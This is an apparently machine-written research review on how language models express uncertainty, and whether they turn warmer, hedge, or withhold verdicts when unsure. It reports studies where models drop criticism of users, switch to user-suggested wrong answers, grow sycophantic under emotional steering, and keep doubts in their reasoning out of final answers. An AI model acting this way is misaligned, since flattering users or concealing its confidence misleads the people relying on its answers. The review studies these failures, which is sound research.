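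The low scores for uncertainty are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the 100 numbers in each prompt were always fairly close together. Under the formula that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used to generate them, the standard deviation ranged from less than one percentage point to about seven. A sensible person might not call any of those forecasts "highly uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the words against the variance of the forecasts instead of their original measure, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also accept that some of the caution may be appropriate.

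The result for likelihood is more informative because it shows that at least one recent model can match words to probabilities very well when it is given the probabilities. If such a model fails to express its own doubts, a lack of vocabulary can't be the reason. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines the reverse task, in which models read a phrase and estimate the probability. The models put the phrases in roughly the same order as people do, but their estimates are too high.

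### What gets lost on the way to the reader

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the confidence in a model's probabilities with the confidence its words express and the confidence readers perceive. They gave 23 open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is the expected calibration error, and zero is ideal.

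The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters were the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.11. Agreement between repeated answers came next, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. Some verbal answers expressed unreasonably low confidence, below the 25% accuracy of a blind guess among four options.

Asking for a hedged answer also affected the model's probabilities. Their calibration error was 0.28 when the model had to give a confidence phrase along with its answer letter. This is a problem for experiments that tell models to hedge, because the instruction may change the confidence that the hedge is meant to convey.

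The ranking may not hold for ordinary conversation. When Terranova and colleagues tested a smaller set of models without answer options, the error was 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for hedges. Both did poorly, but hedges did slightly better, perhaps because token probabilities in free text depend so much on phrasing.

Readers also differ in how they interpret these phrases. Up to ten native speakers of each language gave a lower and an upper limit for how confident each phrase sounded. In English, the limits averaged 39% and 61%, a range of about 22 percentage points for a single reader. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most tentative phrases than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers heard less in the most confident ones. A phrase that conveys a model's confidence accurately to one reader may therefore mislead another, and translation can also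 change how confident it sounds.

Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gani and colleagues scored these steps for seven models and found that training in reasoning didn't by itself make them more faithful. On olympiad mathematics, the model QwQ-32B got 87% of the answers right, and its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of very hard expert questions, it got 11% right, and decisiveness fell to 0.55. Its wording became more tentative on the harder questions, but decisiveness fell much less than accuracy.

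Whether this wording was faithful is harder to judge, because three methods of measuring confidence gave different averages (0.82, 0.70 and 0.61) for the same steps on the expert questions. The model sounded far too modest by the first method and nearly right by the last. QwQ-32B's average faithfulness was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the method. A model that always used the same middling phrase (D = 0.5) would score 0.75 if its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

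Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's wording matched its accuracy better when it reasoned for longer. But they scored final answers, while Gani and colleagues scored the intermediate steps, which many users never read.

### What human doubt has that stated confidence lacks

Ulmer and colleagues argue that all this work has too narrow an aim. They propose "anthropomimetic uncertainty", the principle that models should express doubt in some of the ways people do. Of the 53 papers they reviewed on stated confidence, 61% used numbers, and only 19% considered replies in which the doubt is a natural part of the sentence.

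The first problem Ulmer and colleagues find is that models express uncertainty inconsistently. People differ in what they mean by "possible", but each person tends to use the word in a steady way. To see whether models do too, the researchers put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee who wants to impress the boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen speaking to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Depending on the model and the role, hedges appeared almost entirely with wrong answers or more often with right ones.

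The questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the extra hedging, but deference probably can. This is a problem for the signal account, because a polite hedge looks the same as one that comes from doubt. It also suggests a version of the common-cause account in which a delicate social situation makes a reply both gentler and more tentative, however uncertain the model is. Habit may also play a part, since how often expressions appeared in the models' replies correlated moderately with how often they appeared in several large collections of text.

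Ulmer and colleagues also want models to give reasons for their doubt. A user who reads "It might be a compressed nerve" can't tell whether the model lacks medical knowledge or details such as which fingers tingle. The kind admission is better because it gives a reason. The researchers also want models to consider what the user already knows and how much risk she will tolerate, and to choose sensibly between words and numbers. People often prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

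### Hedging can be corrected

If models could not produce informative hedges at all, a lack of them would reveal little about the choice between warmth and candour. But several methods do improve them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and rewrite its answers afterwards. The procedure can start from several measures of confidence, and the version that worked best starts from agreement between samples. With the tingling hand as an invented example, it goes like this:

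1. The system samples 20 answers and groups them by meaning. If 18 of them name a compressed nerve, the initial confidence is 0.9.
2. It corrects this number with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known: new confidence = σ(w × logit(old confidence) + b). Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), σ reverses that operation, and w and b are the fitted values. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, then 0.9 becomes about 0.65.
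3. It searches a list of hedging phrases, each stored with a record of how confident it sounds and how much the ratings vary. It first picks the 30 phrases whose average is closest to 0.65, then the five whose whole range of ratings fits best.
4. A second language model uses these phrases to rewrite the answer, for example as "It's probably a compressed nerve."

Yeh and colleagues tried this on five open models, fitting the formula to 30% of each dataset and testing it on the rest. Calibration error in the wording fell by 50% on a broad multiple-choice exam, by 59% on reading comprehension and by 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The method did better than telling the model to hedge. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of phrases, so the list seems to help. When they fitted the formula to one dataset and applied it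 to another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%.

Three small language models, rather than human readers, rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The same three had supplied the ratings for the list of phrases, so the method may be partly tuned to their ratings, although Yeh and colleagues did check the models against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected. Sampling 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation.

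Yeh and colleagues also report gains in "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement with the truth, not with the model's own confidence. In the example, the second step deliberately makes the wording less faithful in the usual sense. The model's measured confidence is 0.9 and the new phrase conveys 0.65, so F is 0.75. This change helps the user if the model is overconfident, but a researcher who wants to know whether tone follows the model's own doubt should use the original replies.

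Training can teach a model to hedge more accurately. Tao and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-8B's sampled answers agreed with each other, then fine-tuned the model on sentences hedged to match. Without any instruction to hedge, the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one rose from 50% to 73% on one set of questions, and from 48% to 58% on SimpleQA. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for matching its words to its measured confidence. The original Llama 3.1 8B's words matched its confidence especially poorly when that confidence was low, while the trained version's matched about equally well at every level. The substitution account predicts that comfort will replace candour when confidence is low, so a model trained this way would be a useful comparison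 in a study of warmth.

### Nobody scored the sympathy

None of these experiments on hedges and confidence measured warmth, and most left little room for it. Liu and Cohan asked for succinct answers. Terranova and colleagues' raters also judged how fluent and readable the phrases were, but not how friendly. Tao and colleagues told their raters to give a score of zero to refusals such as "I am sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", so the apology counted as part of the refusal.

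Cerda-Mardini and colleagues included frightening subjects such as cancer and anaphylaxis, but the models could reply only with phrases from a list. They cite earlier work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the user sounded anxious or the situation was severe. This suggests that a user's fear can make a model explain less, though it doesn't show that the model offers comfort instead.

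Li and colleagues scored hedges, boosters and emotional reactions in the same replies, which comes closer to answering the question. But they compared these scores with whether the reply took a stance, not with how confident the model was.

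## Are replies warmer when the model is unsure or withholds a verdict?

No known study measures both a model's confidence and the warmth of its replies on the same questions. Even *MetaFaith* (2025), which prompts models to make their tone reflect their confidence, tells them to use qualifiers and fillers such as "I guess", not to express sympathy.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who scored the warmth of replies with and without a verdict. If the substitution account is right, replies without a verdict should offer comfort more often.

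### Judgements that users never hear

Li and colleagues compared how models judge a stranger with how they judge the user. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. They first showed each post to seven models as the words of an unnamed third party and asked for comments, using five different wordings, and took the majority judgement as each model's independent view. Then they sent the same post as an ordinary user message with no instructions. GPT-4.1 labelled the judgement in each reply, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 140.

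In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. Given this as a stranger's story, a model called the behaviour highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, the model suggested that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial". When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad, it called it interesting that the user had kept their cool.

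When the narrator was a stranger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with them in 94% of the conflicts, and Qwen 2.5 7B, the most lenient model, did so in 58%. When the narrator was the user, Claude dropped 28% of its critical judgements, GPT-5 dropped 41% and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46%. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama criticised the user in only 4% of the cases where it had found no fault with the stranger, and Claude never did.

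On unpopular opinions, models rarely went from disagreeing to fully agreeing, and more often moved to a mixed view or stopped taking a stance. When responding to the user, GPT-5 took no stance in 23.5% of cases where its independent view was mixed and 17.6% of cases where it had disagreed.

To test the effect of mood, Li and colleagues told the models that the user had recently been sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. They usually put this in the system prompt, the background instructions a model reads before the conversation. In the conflicts, loneliness increased the share of dropped criticisms by an average of 12.9 percentage points and distress by 10.3. The models also became gentler with joyful users, with an average increase of 7.8 points.

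The effect on opinions was larger for some models. GPT-4o went from disagreement to no stance 63 percentage points more often when the user had been angry, and 58 points more often when the user had been distressed, than when it had no information about the user's mood. Both figures come from only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o seldom disagreed in the first place. Claude hardly changed on the opinion posts. In the conflicts, the user's mood affected Claude more when the user mentioned it in conversation than when it was in the system prompt. When the user mentioned distress, the share of criticisms Claude dropped rose by 16 points.

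### What the models wrote instead

Li and colleagues read the replies that took no stance on a user's opinion and identified several ways models avoided doing so. The most common was to respond only to the least controversial part of the post. For example, when a user accused a political group of hypocrisy and pointed to hostile comments online, models replied that online discussions can become heated. Other replies restated the user's opinion and added "it's a complex issue" or "I hear you". Gemini 2.5 Flash did this most often. DeepSeek-V3 was the most likely to shift from the opinion to the user's presumed feelings and call them real and valid. GPT-5 sometimes asked an open-ended question that led away from the claim.

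Only the replies about the user's feelings closely resemble the comforting reply to the woman with the tingling hand. "I hear you" is slightly warm, but a remark about heated discussions is neutral, which shows that a model can evade a question without sounding warm.

Replies that took no stance were the warmest on average, disagreeing replies were also fairly warm, and agreeing replies were the least warm. Li and colleagues measured warmth as the probability of a strong emotional reaction, according to a classifier trained on the emotional-reactions part of EPITOME. The ranking is a little surprising if warmth is a form of flattery, because agreeing replies would then presumably be the warmest. Perhaps models add sympathy when a reply might disappoint the user, and so add less when they agree.

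Replies were significantly warmer with the mood information than without it in all 49 combinations of model and mood. Hedges were also significantly more frequent in 35 of the 49.

The second result is good evidence for part of the common-cause account. The post was the same each time, and a juror's recent sadness is no new reason for a model to doubt that hiding a conflict of interest is wrong. Yet information about mood made replies both warmer and more tentative. Someone who compared these replies with replies to users whose mood was unknown would see warmth and hedging rise together, and might wrongly conclude that the models had become less sure. The experiment doesn't show whether mood also changes a model's measured confidence.

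Li and colleagues also compared the emotions in each post with those in the reply. These emotions differed most when the reply took no stance, which they interpret as a sign that the comfort was generic. That may be right, but a calm, soothing reply to a furious post would also differ greatly in emotion, and it might be exactly what the user needs.

### Some of the warmth comes from the label

The link between warmth and a missing verdict is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because of how Li and colleagues defined "no stance". The examples in their instructions to GPT-4.1 included replies that "only validate emotions", which are bound to be warm, and replies that redirect the user to coping advice.

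Suppose ten replies take no stance. Four only validate the user and score 0.9 for warmth, while the other six change the subject and score 0.3. Their average is (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.54. If replies that take a stance average 0.3, replies that don't will look much warmer, even though the six that change the subject are no warmer than replies that do.

The four validating replies could still be harmful. At least on the surface, they match the substitution account, so it would be useful to know how common such replies are. Li and colleagues describe the kinds of evasion but don't count how often each occurs.

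The averages for each stance also combine different posts and models. A post about a painful subject may attract both sympathy and evasion, and a generally chatty model may also be more evasive. The comparisons between moods avoid this problem because they use the same posts and models throughout.

Another difficulty is that many users hadn't asked for a verdict. People on the first forum ask whether they were in the wrong, but people on the second mostly state an opinion. The third-party prompts included an explicit request for comments, but the user's messages didn't. A model that takes no stance on an opinion may therefore be responding sensibly to someone who only wanted to vent. This can't explain the effect of mood, since the request was absent in either case.

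The biggest problem for the present question is that the models could usually judge the text and had already done so. Li and colleagues also report how often the five wordings led to the same judgement, which is a rough measure of confidence. On the conflicts, the average share of wordings that produced the majority judgement ranged from 88% to 97% across the six models they list. With two possible judgements, the lowest possible share is 60%, a three-to-two split. For the opinions, which had four possible labels, the range was 82% to 92%.

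Nearly all the changes in the models' judgements favoured the user. If the models had simply been unsure, more of the changes should have favoured the stranger in the conflict. Much of this behaviour is therefore better described as withholding an opinion than as covering for uncertainty.

The same data could provide a more direct test. Each post has five independent judgements, so one could compare posts on which a model's judgements all agreed with posts on which they split three to two. If uncertainty makes models warmer, replies to users should be warmer in the second group when the posts compared have the same mood and a similar level of emotion. Five judgements are too few to measure confidence precisely, but the test would require no new replies.

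Boosters such as "definitely" and "absolutely" might have helped to separate the accounts. A warm reply with few of them would fit the idea that warmth signals doubt better than a warm reply full of them. But Li and colleagues contradict themselves about which replies had more boosters. They first write that boosters were most frequent in agreeing replies and in replies without a stance, but their closing summary includes replies without a stance among those with fewer boosters. They also describe the variation with mood as modest, although mood significantly increased boosters in 42 of 49 comparisons, once by more than a standard deviation. Given these inconsistencies, it is safer to draw no conclusion from the boosters.

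### Anxious patients get longer replies with fewer numbers

A model can also withhold a number. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) posed as patients and asked four chatbots to interpret ten words for medical risk, such as "rare" and "likely". They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. They asked each model 800 questions in March 2025.

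GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of their replies, compared with 76% for Grok 2.0 and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.63, and a serious condition multiplied them by 3.25. These odds are the chance of getting no number divided by the chance of getting one, so this doesn't mean that anxious patients went without a number 4.63 times as often. Claude left out the number in 43% of its replies to anxious patients. If half of its questions were anxious, as the margins of error suggest, the figure for calm patients was about 19%.

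Anxious wording from patients made the replies 69% longer and somewhat easier to read, but less likely to include the figure. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore suggest that the models weren't simply explaining less.

Jackson and colleagues measured length and readability, not warmth, so their results don't show what the extra text contained. If it was mostly comfort, the result would fit the substitution account well. But it could also have been advice to see a doctor, or an explanation of why doctors use the word "rare" inconsistently.

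They did collect evidence on whether the models had a number to give, by instructing them in a second experiment to answer with a single probability. For calm questions about mild conditions, Gemini gave the same number every time for five of the ten words, including 20% for "unlikely". Judged by repeated sampling, it was completely confident about those words, yet it had hardly ever given a number without being asked in the first experiment.

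Models can give consistent numbers that are still poor estimates. European guidelines for describing side effects use "common" for risks of 1% to 10%, but the models' averages ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%. The word is also ambiguous in everyday use, so a model could reasonably decline to give a single number, but that reason applies equally when the patient is calm.

Even when the models had to give a number, the user's anxiety or the seriousness of the condition significantly affected it in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. Some change may be appropriate, since people use "rare" differently for a rash and a heart attack. But lowering the number only because the patient sounds frightened would be a kind of reassurance.

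Newer models may be more consistent across subjects. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 described risk in nearly the same way whether the subject was cancer or restaurants, and that higher stakes had no systematic effect across the nine models they tested. But their prompts didn't include an anxious patient, and their fixed list of phrases didn't allow a kinder reply that gave no answer. Their findings therefore don't show that newer models have stopped becoming warmer when they are unsure or withhold a verdict.

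### Unsure models give way more easily

The missing measurement in both of these studies is the model's confidence at the moment of replying. Guo and colleagues did measure confidence, and compared it with how readily a model abandons its answer for one that the user suggests. Their method, called MUSE, has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question with ten options 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculate the entropy of the chosen answers.
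2. Ask a shorter version with four options, the right answer and three wrong ones picked at random, and record the model's choice.
3. Suggest a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask the model to decide between it and its original choice.
4. Compare how often the model switches when its entropy was zero with how often it switches when its entropy was higher.

The researchers tested seven models on questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model switched, first when it was certain and then when it was unsure.

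| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.5 → 35.1 | 10.1 → 37.6 | 16.2 → 29.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 → 48.2 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 10.0 → 53.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 5.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 4.6 |

Uncertainty increased switching by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the two medical subjects, 13.7 in business and 27.5 in economics. Without Llama, the average increase in economics is about 20 points. Llama's overall switching rate in economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was unsure on only about 35 of the 844 questions.

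GPT-5.4 was much more likely to switch when unsure in economics and business, but hardly more likely in diagnosis. Olmo's switching rate barely changed when it was unsure on treatment questions, and fell slightly when it was unsure about business. Olmo was unsure on about three-quarters of the questions in one subject. A model can therefore be uncertain without becoming more compliant.

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", because a model that gave the same answer 100 times has no apparent reason to change it. An exception can arise when a model always chooses the same wrong answer from the ten options. If that answer is missing from the shorter version and the user happens to suggest it, a model that switches is returning to its original answer. With nine wrong options to draw from, the user should suggest that answer on about one in nine of the questions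 where a model is certain of a wrong answer. Returning to an original answer also helps to explain why models switched more often when the researchers deliberately held back the wrong answer that the model had chosen most often.

Giving way when unsure can also be reasonable. A doctor should give a colleague's suggestion more weight when torn between two diagnoses than when certain of one. Social psychologists distinguish this "informational" influence, where people follow someone who may know better, from "normative" influence, where they go along to avoid conflict. Guo and colleagues recommend that a model assisting doctors stay open to correction, while one advising patients should be less willing to change its answer.

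In the main experiment, the user asked the model to consider an alternative without disagreeing with its answer. Models were generally more likely to switch when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. That also looks more like deference to expertise than an attempt to spare someone's feelings. Other kinds of pressure may work differently. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" affect a model's answer through different internal components.

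The models in MUSE answered with a letter, so there was no tone to measure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a test like theirs may miss subtler, stylistic ways of conforming, which would include a warmer tone.

### Why the findings can't simply be joined together

It is tempting to combine the two results. Unsure models are more accommodating, and accommodating replies are warmer, so unsure models should be warmer. Unfortunately, correlations don't work like that. If uncertainty has a correlation of r with accommodation, and accommodation has a correlation of s with warmth, then the correlation between uncertainty and warmth can lie anywhere in the range

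rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.5, the third correlation can be anywhere in the range 0.25 ± 0.75, or from −0.5 to 1. Unsure replies could therefore be noticeably colder even though both links are fairly strong. If r and s are both 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1, so the third correlation has to be positive. Nothing in these experiments suggests links that strong. The experiments also measure different kinds of accommodation, since accepting a wrong answer in an economics test is quite different from declining to criticise a lonely person.

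Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), three language models' replies to mental health questions contained more hedges than human therapists' replies and were slightly more positive in sentiment. This doesn't show that the more hedged replies were also the more positive ones, and a positive reply isn't necessarily warm.

In *VicSim* (2025), a language model plays the victim in simulated conversations with an emergency dispatcher, based on a short summary of the incident. When the summary lacks details, the model tends to invent them. Of the model's sentences that matched the facts poorly, 68% expressed negative emotion, compared with 22% of such sentences from real people.

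Showing that the model uses emotional language to fill gaps in its knowledge would require comparing its inaccurate sentences with its accurate ones, because a model playing a frightened victim may sound frightened all the time. The emotion is also fear or worry in a fictional role, which is very different from an assistant comforting a user.

### Warmth and doubt inside a model

Researchers can also look for a link between warmth and uncertainty in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used activations to study emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all emotions left a vector, or list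 of numbers, for each one, such as "loving" or "calm". These vectors represent concepts, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

The "loving" vector, the closest to warmth, was most active in the supportive passages of replies to people with unlikely beliefs, and weaker where the model pushed back. For example, one user thought a dead grandfather was communicating through flickering lights. The vector was strong while Claude acknowledged the comfort the user found in this, and fell as Claude explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

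Sofroniew and colleagues then added the vector to the model's activations as it replied, a technique called steering. In one scenario, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally responded with polite scepticism and suggested a way to test the belief. Adding the "loving" vector made it call the ability a gift and stop suggesting a test. Subtracting the vector made it blunter than usual. Across the test scenarios, adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting them reduced it but made replies harsher.

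Warmth can cause a model to give in to users, at least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there is less evidence on whether uncertainty causes warmth. The "loving" vector was active before Claude began its reply in all twelve emotional situations tested, which ranged from the death of a dog to a request for anniversary gift ideas. A request for gift ideas gives a model little reason to be uncertain, so an emotional message seems to be enough to activate the vector.

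When Claude did express doubt, other vectors were prominent. During some long reasoning tasks, it repeatedly checked its answers and wrote that it kept second-guessing itself, while the vectors for "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were active. "Panicked" was active when information seemed contradictory, such as when Claude counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. If anything, doubt accompanied tension in these cases. But Claude had nobody to comfort, and Sofroniew and colleagues selected passages where particular vectors were strongest, so the "loving" vector could also have been somewhat active.

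Three of the five word pieces that the "loving" vector suppresses most are "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". "Presumably" is a hedge, and the other two cast doubt on what someone else has said. If the model's representation of warmth also included uncertainty, we would expect the vector to make such words more likely. This is weak evidence, because it rests on five word pieces from a vocabulary of many thousands.

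*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that, in other models, steering towards higher arousal (more intense emotion) increased sycophancy and steering towards lower arousal reduced it. Calm is a low-arousal state, yet it made Claude more sycophantic. The models and tests differed, so both results may be correct, but generalising from Claude alone would be unwise.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal representations of emotion to estimate how uncertain the model is about which emotion a text expresses. This could help detect when a model has misread a user's mood, but it doesn't show whether the model becomes warmer when it can't answer the user's question.

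*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model could partly predict a language model's confidence from its activations just before the language model answered a multiple-choice question. The activations accounted for 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure. These confidence signals also drove the language model's decisions to abstain, so a missing answer in that setting reflected doubt, unlike many of the missing judgements in the Reddit experiment.

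One could therefore measure confidence and the "loving" vector in the same model as it replies to the same message. If doubt makes models warmer, artificially weakening the confidence signal should strengthen the "loving" vector and produce more sympathetic replies, even when the user's message is emotionally neutral. If doubt and warmth instead have a common cause, weakening the confidence signal should not affect warmth.

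## What do models do when the question itself is unclear?

Even a well-informed model has reason to be unsure when the user leaves something out of the question. The substitution account predicts that models will offer comfort in such cases, when they should ask a clarifying question or admit they don't know. On factual questions, though, models usually just answer.

### Three kinds of unclear question

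A question can have several meanings, omit a fact that the answer depends on, or concern something that neither the user nor the model has the evidence to settle.

| What is unclear | Example | An honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning | "Who played Annie?" | Name the actress in each film version, or ask which version the user means |
| A missing fact | A vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog | Ask what the dog weighs, and explain how to work out the dose |
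| Someone else's mind | A supervisor was cold in two meetings, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it | Give several explanations and admit that the meetings don't show which is right |

The question about Annie comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), the dog from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) and the supervisor from *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026). The woman with the tingling hand has left out facts, such as which fingers tingle.

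Asking for clarification isn't always the best response to an unclear question. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies vague questions about Indian mutual funds. One fund returned 14.72% a year under its "Direct" plan and 13.97% under its "Regular" plan, which has different fees. If the user doesn't say which plan they hold, the model can give both figures and label them. Yadav and colleagues think a model should ask only when it has no basis for an answer.

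An unclear question doesn't always lower a model's measured confidence. If a model is asked who starred in *Annie* and names the star of the 1982 film every time, the entropy of its answers is zero, even though two later versions had different stars. Studies of ambiguous questions therefore show how models respond to unclear wording, which isn't quite the same as how they respond to their own uncertainty.

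### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, a collection whose annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to say whether it was ambiguous. Another model then checked the answers for refusals and clarifying questions. The table shows results for six of the models.

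| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification of ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification of clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
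| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, although most could identify the majority of them when told to look for them. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters prefer replies that seem helpful, so models get little reward for pointing out that a question is ambiguous.

The models often fail to ask about questions they recognise as ambiguous, but they also recognise ambiguity less well than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2.5-14B labelled nearly as many clear questions as unclear ones "ambiguous", so its judgement was almost useless. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, applying that label to unclear questions about 24 percentage points more often than to clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but asked them slightly more often when the original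 question was clear. The models had also been told to answer, which may partly explain why they didn't ask more often.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. A passage about one film version of *Annie*, for example, supplies an answer but doesn't show that the user meant that version.

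People often don't ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined conversations in which one Minecraft player told another what to build. The builders almost never asked what an ambiguous "that" referred to. They guessed, placed the blocks and then asked a question such as "like that?" They did ask about missing facts, such as the colour of the blocks. Guessing is sensible when the other person can correct a mistake in seconds, which isn't the case with a dog's medicine.

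Asking clarifying questions can even make the final answer worse. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested models in conversations with simulated users. On AmbigQA, a strategy built around clarifying questions cut the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Conversations became more than twice as long, and many of the questions were repetitive or irrelevant. So a model that seldom asks questions isn't necessarily concealing uncertainty.

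The newest models are better at pointing out what is unclear, at least when the material they are given shows the alternatives. Yadav and colleagues gave eleven current models fund records with the plans labelled, then asked about returns without specifying the plan or how the investor had paid in. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned that the question left a choice open in every scored answer. However, these two models also extracted the information used for scoring, and the study scored only the answers on which they agreed.

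Models did much worse when they had a single, ambiguously labelled figure. Asked for the net inflow into a fund category, GPT-4.1 reported a number labelled "growth", which was really the change in assets and was 2.9 times too high. Three older models gave 162 answers of this kind and asked the user a question in only one. Seven of the eight models tested this way were wrong in 69% to 90% of their answers. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 30% and mostly pointed out the problem or asked the user. Yadav and colleagues, who work at a finance company, designed the tests to show how such errors arise, so the rates don't measure how common the errors are in ordinary use.

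These results count against the idea that unclear questions always make replies warmer. Between 81% and 93% of the replies to Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions gave an answer without refusing or asking for clarification, much like the plain reply about the compressed nerve. But people rarely need reassurance when they ask who played Annie, so these results are little help in judging how models reply to frightened users.

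### When a necessary fact is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. They counted a reply as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger versions of Llama did no better than smaller ones. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) uses the same categories and reports accuracy of 64% to 72% on questions with unknown answers, but only 17% to 42% when the context lacked necessary details. Models seem more willing to say that nobody knows the answer than to tell a user, such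 as the woman with the tingling hand, that they have left something out.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The models became much worse at noticing missing context when they were fine-tuned on example conversations, before any training on preferences. The researchers suggest that few of those conversations contained questions with missing context. If so, models' failure to ask for more information can't be entirely due to human raters preferring comforting or confident answers.

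Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so a user who read only the answer would see a confident reply.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with newer models. Some of its questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning and often answered anyway. Rewarding small models for not reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average, and the models could still solve ordinary problems.

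All the reasoning models did worse than people, but the comparison favours the people. People saw examples and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a reply, although their prompt warned them that information might be missing. The test therefore compared whether people could recognise a flawed question with whether models pointed out the flaw in their replies. Su and Cardie's results show that models can do much better on the first measure than on the second.

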